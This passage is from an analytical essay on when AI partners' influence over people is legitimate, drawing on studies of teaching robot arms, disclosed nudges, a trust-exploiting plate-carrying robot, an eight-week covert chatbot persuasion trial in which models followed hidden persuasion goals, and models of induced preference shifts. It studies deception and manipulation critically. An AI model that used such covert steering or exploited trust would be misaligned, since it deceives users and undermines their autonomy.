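Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob even if he ends up with a true belief, because he never agreed to this, she has put her judgement in place of his, and whatever he decides as a result is less his own. The belief is also fragile, since Bob won't know what to say when he comes across the missing facts. And if Anna is the one who is wrong about abortion, she has lost the chance for Bob to correct her.

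Breakey writes about arguments, but a robot arm can do the same with experience. A heavy arm's lag is hard to feel in slow movements, so a beginner who made only slow movements might decide that the arm was light. To prevent this, the software could steer her away from slow movements. She would then estimate the arm's weight accurately, but be puzzled the first time she reached slowly for a full glass.

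This doesn't necessarily wrong her. Breakey doesn't object to people who use limited time to make their strongest points, and he makes an exception for teaching children, partly because good teaching eventually lets them judge for themselves what the teacher left out. Adults who know they are having a lesson can also expect the clearest examples first, but they would expect to see the awkward ones eventually. The software should therefore let the woman make slow movements once she can interpret them, and her estimate should still hold after she has made them. The program that steered people towards one of two squares fails this test, because it hid wins that were evidence against the preference it was building.

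### Exaggeration and caricature

The teaching arm that Tian and colleagues tested not only selected experiences but also exaggerated its own error at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes exaggerating the advantages of a choice in its opening list of manipulative tactics, but exaggeration is also a standard way of making things clear. For example, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that legible robots typically exaggerate their motion towards the goal.

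A legible reach is easier to defend than an exaggerated lag. When an arm swings wide to show that it is going for the left-hand cup, the path is exaggerated, but the observer is trying to work out the goal and gets it right. An arm that exaggerates its lag overstates what its user is trying to estimate, so if she took one of those movements at face value, she would think the arm was heavier than it is.

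But people don't usually base their whole estimate on one movement. In the earlier numerical example, two exaggerated pushes brought the woman's estimate of the arm's weight almost exactly to the true value. Her estimate never came close to the exaggerated weight, and after each push it was nearer the truth than it would have been without the exaggeration.

People who look at a caricature know that the nose isn't really that big, but the woman thinks the arm moved like that by itself, and the software's designers chose to let her think so. If nobody has told her about the exaggeration, the designers are deceiving her about a few movements in order to inform her about the arm's weight. That is a small deception, much less serious than giving her a false estimate that lasts, but good results don't make it honest. If she knows that the arm will exaggerate its lag for the first minute, then the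 exaggeration is like a caricature and doesn't deceive her.

The deception becomes more serious if she has to decide something while it lasts. Suppose the company offered her a paid assistance plan at the end of that minute, just after the arm had felt far heavier than it is. She might later form an accurate estimate, but by then she would have bought the plan. An exaggerated lesson should therefore be kept apart from any choice that depends on how hard the arm is to use.

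There is also a limit to how much exaggeration helps. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot's movements could depart from what people expected. Departures within that limit made the robot's goal easier to read, but larger ones confused people and made them much less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. The experiment was about reading a goal, so the limit for conveying weight could be quite different, but a designer should expect to find one.

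The same defence doesn't work for the driverless car. Suppose it held its course until the last moment to look as if it would merge regardless, although its software would always have braked. The commuter can't average this with other noisy observations, because he has to decide at once whether to brake. If he does brake, he never finds out that the car would have braked too.

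## Disclosure and consent

An influence is more suspect when it depends on a person's ignorance. The car's bluff depends on it, because a driver who knew about the bluff wouldn't brake, but the woman with the robot arm could know all about her lessons and still learn from them. However, there are several things a person might be ignorant of.

### What there is to disclose

People could know five things about an AI partner: that it is a machine, that it adapts to them, that its software is meant to change them, what change is intended, and what method it uses. The first is obvious with a robot arm but may not be with an opponent in an online game.

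The honest arm exaggerates its weight for a push or two so the woman learns the true value sooner, while the dishonest one teaches her a false value. Telling her more would affect the two arms differently.

| What she knows | Honest arm | Dishonest arm |
|---|---|---|
| Software shares the controls | The lesson works | The deception works |
| The software adapts to her | The lesson works | The deception works |
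| It is meant to change her sense of the weight | The lesson works | The deception works unless she becomes suspicious |
| What she is meant to believe, and whether it is true | The lesson works | The deception fails |
| How the software alters each push | The lesson works, but more slowly | The deception fails |

She learns more slowly in the last row because she can correct for the exaggeration. In the earlier numerical example, if she knows that the first push feels 0.6 too heavy and subtracts that, her estimate rises only to 0.58, as it would after an unaltered push, instead of 0.76. The developers could keep some of the benefit by telling her beforehand that some early pushes will exaggerate the lag, without saying which ones.

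Governments that use nudges face a similar choice. They can disclose this in public records or tell people when they are making the decision. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, suggests that to guard against manipulation, people need to know at least that a nudge is present and what it is meant to make them do. For the arm, that means the third and fourth rows of the table.

### Robots that exploit trust

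*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) analyzes what a robot can gain when a person doesn't know its objective. In one example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds, and each can bring up to two plates per round. Each earns a point for every plate on the table at the end, but loses θu² points per round, where u is the number of plates they carried in that round and θ sets the size of the penalty for carrying. θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

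If the person knows the robot's θ, the robot carries two plates in each round. It earns 4 − 0.2 × (2² + 2²) = 2.4, and the person earns 4. If the person doesn't know θ, the robot does better by bringing one plate and then stopping. A trusting person assumes the robot isn't trying to influence anyone, concludes it must find plates very hard to carry, and brings two. The robot then earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 2² = 2. By misleading the person, the robot earns 0.4 more than it would if the person knew θ, and the person earns 2 less.

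A general warning doesn't always help. If the person knows that the robot takes their beliefs into account but has no idea how heavily its objective penalizes carrying, they still bring two plates. If they have good reason to expect a small penalty, they recognize the trick and the robot carries everything, whereas a trusting person with the same expectation is still fooled. Knowing the robot's actual objective protects the person in both cases. Telling people what a system is rewarded for is therefore a much stronger disclosure than telling them "This system adapts to you."

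Losey and Sadigh have a benign use in mind. People who use assistive or rehabilitation robots can come to rely on the help and stop trying, so a robot that seems less helpful might get them to do more. Ten volunteers used a keyboard to balance a pole on a simulated cart with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped, and the other began by tipping the pole so that the person would take over. People did more of the work with the second version (t(9) = 4.8, p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright for less time.

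They also came to think the second robot wasn't trying to keep the pole up. Their agreement that this was its goal averaged 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for the first robot. They were wrong, because the second robot's objective included keeping the pole up and getting them involved. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well.

A patient who knew the robot's real objective might wait for it to catch the pole. But a therapist could program the robot to announce that it will stop helping for a minute, and then to stop. The patient would then have a true reason to try. The experiment didn't include a robot like this, so it doesn't show that the deception was necessary.

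### When hiding information helps both sides

The plate-carrying robot had its own interests, but in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) ask whether a robot should ever hide information from a partner with exactly the same goal. They call a robot opaque if people end up with the same belief about it regardless of what it can do.

In their simplest example, a worker and a robot jointly move along a line from 0 to 2. Reaching a block at 0 is worth one point, and reaching a block at 2 is worth two. They start at 0.6 and have five moves. On each move, the worker can shift their shared position by 0.2. A capable robot can add 0.1 in either direction, but a "confused" one can only add 0.1 to the left. The worker thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

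With a confused robot, the pair could get no further right than 0.6 + 5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 1.1. Heading for the far block all the way is therefore worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, while the near block is worth a guaranteed 1 point. A capable robot could try to demonstrate its ability, but this simulated worker revises her beliefs gradually and there is little time. The best policy is therefore to go left, even when the robot is capable.

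This misleads the worker as well as leaving her uninformed. In the simulation, she becomes certain that the robot is confused, even when it is capable. The belief does the pair no harm in this task, but she might carry it into the next one.

The researchers then varied how long the interactions lasted and how fast people learned. Opacity was the best policy more often when interactions were short or people learned slowly, because revealing the robot's abilities through movement uses up moves.

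Real users also scored higher with opaque partners. Thirty people shared control of a simulated car online, for three moves at a time, and 13 built block towers with a real arm. When judging whether the arm was capable, people in the block study were right 75% of the time with a transparent robot and 48% of the time with an opaque one, which is no better than guessing. Neither group had a clear preference, though the researchers had expected people to prefer the opaque robots. People may have scored higher partly because an opaque arm chose the same blocks whatever its abilities, which made it easier to coordinate with.

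These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The robots could communicate only by moving, so the experiments measured the downside of showing people something, but not of telling them. A "small blocks only" label on the arm would use up no moves. The robot's policy could also be public, since a worker who knew that it always stacks small blocks, regardless of what it can lift, could coordinate with it just as well. The case for opacity is weakest in long partnerships, where lasting adaptation is most likely.

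### Announced nudges

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark". This worried a House of Lords committee in 2011, so it accepted a weaker standard than direct disclosure. Under that standard, a perceptive person should be able to tell that a nudge is being used.

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether preselected answers still influence people who know about them. The researchers asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. Each form came with answers already ticked, which favoured either comfort or prolonging life at random. The researchers told some people about the ticked answers before they began and the rest afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.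 The table gives the share of people who chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Warned beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Told afterwards, then given a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Disclosure may have weakened the default's effect, but it didn't remove it. But the defaults made no difference to people's overall goal for their care. More than three quarters chose comfort whichever answers were ticked in advance, presumably because they already had firm views.

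The warning was also unusual because it explained that other participants had received the opposite answers, so nobody could read the ticks as advice. A hospital that announced a default would normally be recommending it, and Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that the recommendation would make the default more persistent.

In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) used a default to encourage people to give €8 in real money from a €10 fee towards climate protection. Some participants learned that the default might influence them, some learned its purpose, and some learned both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect. But in an earlier version of the paper, Bruns and colleagues called the findings on disclosing the possible influence "somewhat inconclusive".

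Most later experiments also found that disclosing a nudge did not significantly weaken it. Große Hokamp and Weimann (2021), in *Nudging Openly*, told players of a cooperation game how and why a default was pushing them to contribute, and found no significant change in their behaviour. *Nudging*, an experiment with 623 people, found that more people followed a default when they knew about it. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that transparency slightly increased the effect on behaviour. Michaelsen found only one study of defaults with real stakes in which disclosure reduced compliance. In that study, the share of people who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50%.

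Many participants in experiments on disclosed defaults may not have understood the disclosure. Michaelsen reports that in several studies, only about half or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about it. In others, many people had already noticed the nudge that was supposed to be hidden. The researcher who paid the participants was usually also the one nudging them, so disclosure may have made them more obliging by showing more clearly what the researcher wanted. In one case, the message had a larger effect than the default it was supposed to explain. The experiments therefore show that a default usually still works when it is announced, but they don't show that people who understand an influence usually accept it.

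Applying them directly to AI partners would also be risky. People can see a default on the page and reject it with a click, but someone who knows that a robot arm exaggerates its lag may still be unable to feel which part of a movement came from the software.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden influence with open influence over a much longer period. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it, first for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally, but only briefly and at most once per conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them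 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero, although the shift on the broader attitude scale was statistically significant.

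The two groups received very different amounts of persuasion, so this result doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion weaker. Four in ten people in the covert group never came across the argument. When the chatbot did raise the argument, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation straight afterwards and didn't check whether it lasted. In a separate test during the first four weeks, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, and for some of them the chatbot had instructions to present social media favourably. Those instructions moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden instructions can evidently influence people more when the topic is certain to come up.

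The trial shows that people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still be persuaded. Participants rated the open chatbot far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn. Even the covert version aroused some suspicion. Its users were slightly more likely to call it biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Covert steering by action doesn't face the same obstacles. A chatbot has to wait for someone to mention jobs or taxes, but a robot arm can shape what its user learns every time she pushes the joystick, and a game can do so with every board. People also already have political opinions and hear about politics elsewhere, while the woman learns about the arm's weight almost entirely from using it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained software that controlled when people won, and it swayed their choices within a single session.

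Covert influence is also harder to audit in a robot arm than in a chatbot. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same prompts repeatedly. An auditor could record an arm's movements just as easily, but couldn't tell from a slightly exaggerated lag what the lag was for.

### Kinds of consent

Participants in the chatbot trial agreed at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. This was blanket consent, since they didn't know the topic, which side the chatbot would argue or what method it would use. Blanket consent is defensible in a study that has a fixed end and whose result would be spoiled if participants knew the topic. It is much less convincing when a company's terms of service mention that its product may influence users, because users who agree to some influence haven't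 agreed to whatever influence the company later chooses.

A request for specific consent can be short. The arm's developers could tell the woman, "For the first few sessions, the arm will sometimes exaggerate its lag so that you learn how it moves. You can turn this off." That covers the aim, the method and how to opt out. She must still get the ordinary assistance if she turns the exaggeration off, or she can withdraw her consent only by giving up the help she needs.

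It also matters when people find out. Michaelsen reports that in some studies, people who learned about a nudge beforehand thought no worse of whoever was responsible, while in others, people who learned about it afterwards did think worse of them. People who find out afterwards are also too late to refuse the influence, though they can still forgive it.

People often consent by taking on a role. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) notes that many people willingly submit to persuasion in coaching, weight management and skill training. A pupil expects the teacher to choose the examples, and a chess player expects traps. But this consent covers only the role. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who gives a client good medical reasons to exercise and also shames them about their body. The client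 asked for coaching, but it would be a stretch to say they asked to be shamed. Likewise, a student who signs up for a car manufacturer's driving coach hasn't agreed to let it make them fonder of the manufacturer's cars.

Bystanders such as the commuter haven't consented to being taught by driverless cars. He can avoid the cars only by staying off the road, and a company can't ask every driver its cars pass. The nearest substitute is public permission, given through traffic law and by regulators who know what the cars are designed to teach people. Public permission justifies less than personal consent does. A learner can accept a false impression for a few minutes for the sake of a better lesson, but nobody has accepted one on the commuter's behalf. The cars should therefore influence him only in ways that leave him with true beliefs and burden him no more than the rules of the road already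 allow.

Some bystanders will take advantage of what a company discloses. If it announced exactly how close another car must come before its self-driving cars give way, aggressive drivers would use that distance to force the cars to yield. The company could still publish the general policy that its cars take gaps when there is room and always brake to avoid a collision. If the cars could no longer merge once drivers knew this, their merging must have depended on other drivers' fear of a crash.

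### Consent that the influence produced

Consent is worth less if the influence itself produced it. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though they disagree about what counts as manipulation. Suppose that for a month the woman's arm made her feel clumsy whenever the assistance was off, and then offered to let the software manage more of her movements. She might sincerely say yes, with the whole plan explained on the screen, but the arm would have created the feeling that led her to agree.

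The obvious remedy is for someone other than the AI partner to ask for consent before the influence begins. That works for the first session. For later decisions, the developers could pause the influence for a while and ask again, although this helps only if its effects fade.

These effects may not fade quickly. When Loewenstein and colleagues told people about the pre-ticked answers and gave them a blank form on which they could easily change their choices, the two groups still differed by 11 points. Some people may have been saving effort or trying to be consistent, but the researchers also suggest that the first form may have led people to think about the decision differently. If so, many would have sincerely endorsed answers that they owed partly to chance.

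### The publicity test

One way to judge an influence without asking for consent each time is to imagine revealing it and consider whether it would still work. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Another version of the test is to consider whether the person would object to the influence if they knew about it.

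AI developers have written related norms for chatbots. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and gives concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples of steering. OpenAI's norm therefore concerns whose purposes the influence serves, whereas Anthropic's is a publicity test. Because a robot arm's planner can't feel discomfort, its developers would have to ask whether they themselves would be comfortable disclosing its influence.

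Written norms don't guarantee that models will follow them, either. Velez and colleagues covertly instructed models to argue an assigned side, under the heading "Private confidential goals". In simulated exchanges, Claude Sonnet 5 argued its assigned side in 53 of 60 cases and DeepSeek V3.2 in 45 of 60.

The two versions of the test can give different results. A default usually still works when it is announced, but that may be because people don't bother to change it. Secretly reducing a rehabilitation robot's help might stop working if the patient knew, even though the patient would be glad to have been fooled. Whether an influence still works after disclosure is therefore evidence about how it works, while evidence about whether people would have agreed to it comes from whether they object.

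A more serious weakness of the second version is that people may accept an influence because it has changed them. Someone who learned to love playing through a game's influence will probably forgive that influence. Their approval would be just as sincere if the change had been bad for them.

Developers can reduce this problem by describing the influence to people who resemble the user but haven't been through it, and asking what they think of it. They could also borrow the design of the advance-directive experiment by steering two groups in opposite directions, telling both groups everything, and asking each person whether they are happy with the result. If each group prefers the outcome it was steered towards, their approval is no evidence that either outcome is better. Steering is a much less likely explanation for their approval if most people in both groups prefer the same outcome.

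## Teaching skills versus changing preferences and goals

People's approval of what they were taught is easier to trust when they have only learned a skill. After the woman learns how heavy her robot arm is, she still wants the cup to arrive upright, so she judges the lesson by the same standard as before. The man who has come to want one more round of the puzzle game may be glad that he wants it, but a month earlier the change might have dismayed him, and it isn't obvious which opinion should count.

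### Means and ends

Teaching a skill helps someone achieve what they already want, while changing a preference or goal changes what they want. We can tell the two apart by checking whether the person's earlier wants, combined with the true information and abilities they have gained since, explain what they now do. The woman pushes her joystick more gently than before because she still wants to keep the cup upright and has a better sense of the arm's weight. The commuter still wants to get to work quickly, but he now expects something different from the driverless car. The man playing the puzzle game has learned little that helps him get what he wanted before, so his extra hours of play need another explanation.

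Some goals are means to a further goal. Suppose a person is steering an object towards the left-hand tray, sees that the tray is full and heads for another. In Tian and colleagues' mathematics, this counts as a change of goal, just as an operator's switch to an easier goal would. But if she only wanted to put the object away, the tray was a means, and she has learned that it won't work. If she had wanted that particular tray, because it was her daughter's, she would have tried to make room in it. The simulated people described earlier also ended up at a tray with room, but only because the arm kept heading there, so they had learned nothing about means.

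Tastes that people acquire by practice are harder to classify. Someone who tries an olive and likes it may have had the taste all along and been wrong about it, but someone who dislikes the first twenty olives and enjoys the next has changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine practice changing a person's tastes in a cooking game she plays with a robot. Each soup needs three onions and one plate and earns 25 points. She also gets θ points of enjoyment for every onion she delivers and 1 − θ for every plate. Doing a job makes her like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

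Suppose she starts at θ = 0, enjoying only the plates. Three onions take her to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. Because a soup needs three times as many onions as plates, someone who loves onions can get up to 3 points of enjoyment from each soup, while someone who loves plates can get only 1. A robot that adds up her enjoyment according to her taste at the time therefore has an incentive to block her way to the plates until she gives in and carries onions. Her liking for onions would be real, but the robot would have produced it to raise the total. A robot that judges everything by her original taste has an incentive to stop her from picking up any onions, even when doing so would help the soup, in case she came to like them. That would keep her from finding out that she could.

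Suppose a boy takes piano lessons because his parents insist, and he wants only to get through the half hour. His teacher shows him how to play evenly and how to pick out the second voice in a fugue, and two years later he loves music. Nothing he wanted at the start explains why he now practises on Sundays, so this is a preference shift, but few people would say that his teacher manipulated him. The skill and the taste are hard to separate, since he couldn't have loved the fugue for its second voice before he could hear it. An AI partner that sets out to teach only skills will sometimes change what people want as well. Once the woman can manage her arm, for example, she may decide that she wants to cook for friends.

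### Changed answers and changed wants

Before anyone can judge a preference shift, they have to establish that one has happened. What people say they prefer can change while what they want stays the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, depends on that possibility. The researchers trained people to choose in the way assumed by software that learns from their choices, and stated that they were not trying to change what those people wanted.

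Participants compared pairs of short drives in a delivery game. A van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and one point for each coin it collected along the way, and it lost a point or two with each move. If one van collects a coin while driving away from the destination and another heads straight for it, the first has the higher score so far, but the second drive has lower regret because its decisions were better. The researchers tried to get people to judge drives either by score so far or by regret. They displayed the relevant figures beside each drive, trained people to work the figures out, or changed only the wording of the question. The table shows how many choices matched the intended standard, first without the intervention and then with it.

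| Intervention | People per group | Judging by score so far | Judging by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

People leaned towards regret even without help, which left less room for improvement in that column. The researchers also suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people.

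Training seems to have changed people's answers more than their opinions. Afterwards, the researchers reminded people of the rule they had learned and asked how often they agreed with it, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People who had learned to judge by regret averaged 6.3, while those who had learned to judge by the score so far averaged 4.2, although both groups followed their rule about equally often. The trained groups also answered a different question from the control group, who said which path they preferred. The score group, for example, said which path had the higher score so far, and a person can answer that correctly without preferring either path.

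These results are consistent with the aim of leaving people's preferences unchanged, but they don't show that it was met. The researchers supplied the goal by teaching everyone what each object in the game was worth, then tested whether people understood those values, not whether they cared about them. A proper test would use something people already care about and measure what they want from it before and after training. Another problem with using the method is that if people answer by following a rule, software that learns from their answers will learn what the rule prescribes, even where people disagree with it.

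### Earlier, later and idealised selves

Someone who learns a skill can judge the lesson by the same standard before and after it. But a change in their preferences also changes the standard they use to judge it, so choosing between their earlier and later judgments means favoring one set of preferences over the other.

Derek Parfit gave a well-known example in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates in several years. He plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. She must either overrule her husband's present wishes or break the promise she made to him when he was young.

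His wife can't settle the matter by learning more about the estates, because the two men may agree about every fact. She also can't simply follow the latest instruction, because the young man foresaw it and asked her to ignore it. An assistant is in much the same position when someone tells it to hold them to a plan and then changes their mind.

Asking the earlier self for permission has another weakness, which the philosopher L. A. Paul described in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Her main realistic example is having a first child. People who have never been parents can't work out how much they will value parenthood, and their preferences may change once they have a child. Paul suggests that they can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.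 Similarly, a company can explain exactly how its AI partner will encourage a love of chess without conveying what it is like to love chess, so even full disclosure may leave someone unable to judge what they are agreeing to.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), sees a smaller gap between the two selves. Someone may take a music class because she suspects there is something worth hearing that she can't yet hear. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she grasps only in part. She is working towards a later self whom she expects to understand music better, so she has grounds for deferring to that self. The boy whose parents sent him to piano lessons had no such grounds, at least in the first year.

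A third possible judge is an idealised self, the person as they would be if they knew all the facts and thought clearly. This helps when a preference rests on a mistake. The woman heading for the full tray would change course if she knew about it, so nobody needs to ask which of her selves is right. It helps less with the Russian, because knowing everything about land and peasants might not make him either a socialist or a conservative. Nobody can consult an idealised self, so whoever builds the system has to guess what it would want. A company that sells chess lessons may guess that everyone's idealised self would want to play chess, because that guess suits its business.

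### A decision model with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues put this disagreement into mathematical form in their 2024 paper. In an ordinary decision model, a system takes actions, the world changes, and one fixed reward function scores what happens. Their model contains a whole set of reward functions, one for each state of mind, θ, that the person could be in. Each action can change both the world and the person:

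$$T(s_{t+1},\, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\, \theta_t,\, a_t)$$

Here s is the state of the world, a is the system's action, and T gives the probability of each combination of world and mind at the next step. The designer still has to decide which θ scores each step. If it is the person's state of mind at the time, the system maximises

$$r_0(\theta_0) + r_1(\theta_1) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta_{H-1})$$

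where r_t(θ) is the score that state of mind θ gives to step t, and H is the number of steps the system plans for. Scoring every step by θ_0 gives the earlier self the final say, and scoring every step by θ_H gives it to the later self. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

In one example, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to normal. When Bob is normal, he scores each round of doing nothing at 10 and each exposure at −100. When he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores doing nothing at −100 and each exposure at 100.

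Suppose the system plans ten rounds ahead and scores each round by Bob's opinion at the time. Doing nothing scores 10 per round, for a total of 100. Exposing him every time scores −100 in the first round, before he is converted, and 100 in each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Over two rounds, exposure would score 0 and doing nothing 20, but over three rounds exposure would score 100 and doing nothing 30. A system that plans at least three rounds ahead will therefore convert him. The ordinary Bob would score the same ten exposures at −1,000 and the converted Bob at 1,000.

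The paper compares eight standards of optimality and finds a fault in each.

| Standard | Whose view counts | What happens to Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His view at each moment | The system converts him | Encourages systems to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | His view at the end | The system converts him | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | His view at the start | The system does nothing | Can lock people into their first preferences |
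| Natural shifts | The views he would have had without the system | The system does nothing | Gives up on helping people do better than they would have alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | His view at each moment, provided the system doesn't change how his views develop | The system does nothing | Often leaves little for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | His present view, one step ahead | The system does nothing | Can miss delayed harm and makes systems less capable |
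| Privileged reward | One view that the designer considers correct | Depends on the view chosen | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every view he could hold, each of which must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | The system does nothing | Often rules out everything except doing nothing |

The danger from the first standard is fairly general. Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible states of mind who can't return to the first after entering the second. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always move the person to the second state if it can keep them happier there, on average, than it ever could in the first. Shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. A recommender that looks only one step ahead may serve clickbait because it pleases users once, while one that looks further ahead would avoid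 it because it then leaves them disillusioned.

Deferring to the earlier self can also push people into changes they regret, though it looks safer. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He would never become one on his own, but his AI assistant can motivate him. Once he is a poet, he hates it. A system that deferred to the original Derek would keep encouraging him to write, however miserable he became.

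### When the numbers are the same but the story differs

Suppose instead that the system is a personal trainer and the person is Diana. When she is tired, she doesn't want the trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once energised, she wants the nudges, including on days when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, although some would call the nudges paternalistic. But Carroll and colleagues give Diana exactly the same numbers as Bob, so no formula that uses only those numbers can give both answers.

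Conspiracy theories are mostly false, so the converted Bob's enthusiasm rests on mistaken beliefs, while the energised Diana needn't be mistaken about anything. The model doesn't capture this difference because θ stands for a person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and moods. Existing methods of inferring what people want from their behaviour tend to mix these together. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer could treat beliefs separately and score events as the person would if their beliefs were correct. That would disqualify much of the converted Bob's testimony and settle the cases of the full tray and the heavy arm, but not a dispute between someone who loves jazz and their earlier self who was bored by it.

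The arithmetic also assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale. If the ordinary Bob knew that the system would weigh his score against nine rounds of later enthusiasm, he could report −1,000 for the first exposure instead of −100. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. A defender of the real-time standard could say that the scores measure real welfare, which nobody can inflate at will, but that would require a way to measure welfare that doesn't depend on what either Bob reports.

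The model also can't directly represent an objection to becoming a certain kind of person, which is often what people care about most, because its reward functions score events in the world. Someone might enjoy gambling every time and still not want to become a gambler. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests letting reward functions score changes from one state of mind to another. Bob's reward function could then penalize the conversion itself as well as the videos.

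### Penalising induced shifts

Designers could try to limit preference shifts without deciding which preferences are best. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this for software that chooses what to show people. The designer first trains a model on records of what past users saw and chose, then uses it to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before it is deployed. The designer then specifies some "safe shifts" and measures how far the predicted changes depart from them. One candidate for a safe shift is the "natural preference shift", which is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random.

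The departure is measured in engagement:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\big]$$

The first term is how much users value the items they choose, given the preferences they developed under the recommender. The second is how much they would have valued the same items with the safe preferences. If a user gets 8 units of value from a cycling video that would have been worth 3 to her with the safe preferences, that video adds 5 to the total. The measure therefore captures engagement that exists only because the recommender changed what users like.

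The researchers tested the idea on simulated users. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single spot, and one that planned only one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree. On the safety measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the one-step recommender, and the one-step recommender scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for unwanted shifts. The penalised recommender still generated engagement.

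This measure would penalise the music teacher. The boy would have gone on disliking the piano without her, so her penalty would grow as he came to love it. The researchers accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless ones. They also describe a large departure as a reason to investigate, and the measure is more convincing in that role than as a final judgment. Random recommendations are not a neutral baseline either, because they would show people many things they would never have looked for. Random movements would be even less useful as a baseline for a robot arm.

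### How the change comes about

If neither self can judge the result neutrally, we can look at how the change happened instead. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* takes this approach, arguing that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. By this standard, a system can also do wrong by keeping people as they are, as the cooking robot does when it stops its partner from trying onions.

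Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it happens rather than on whether the new value is good. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular interest in jazz, but a recommender keeps serving videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate, and Finley's somewhere in between. Her criterion is how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

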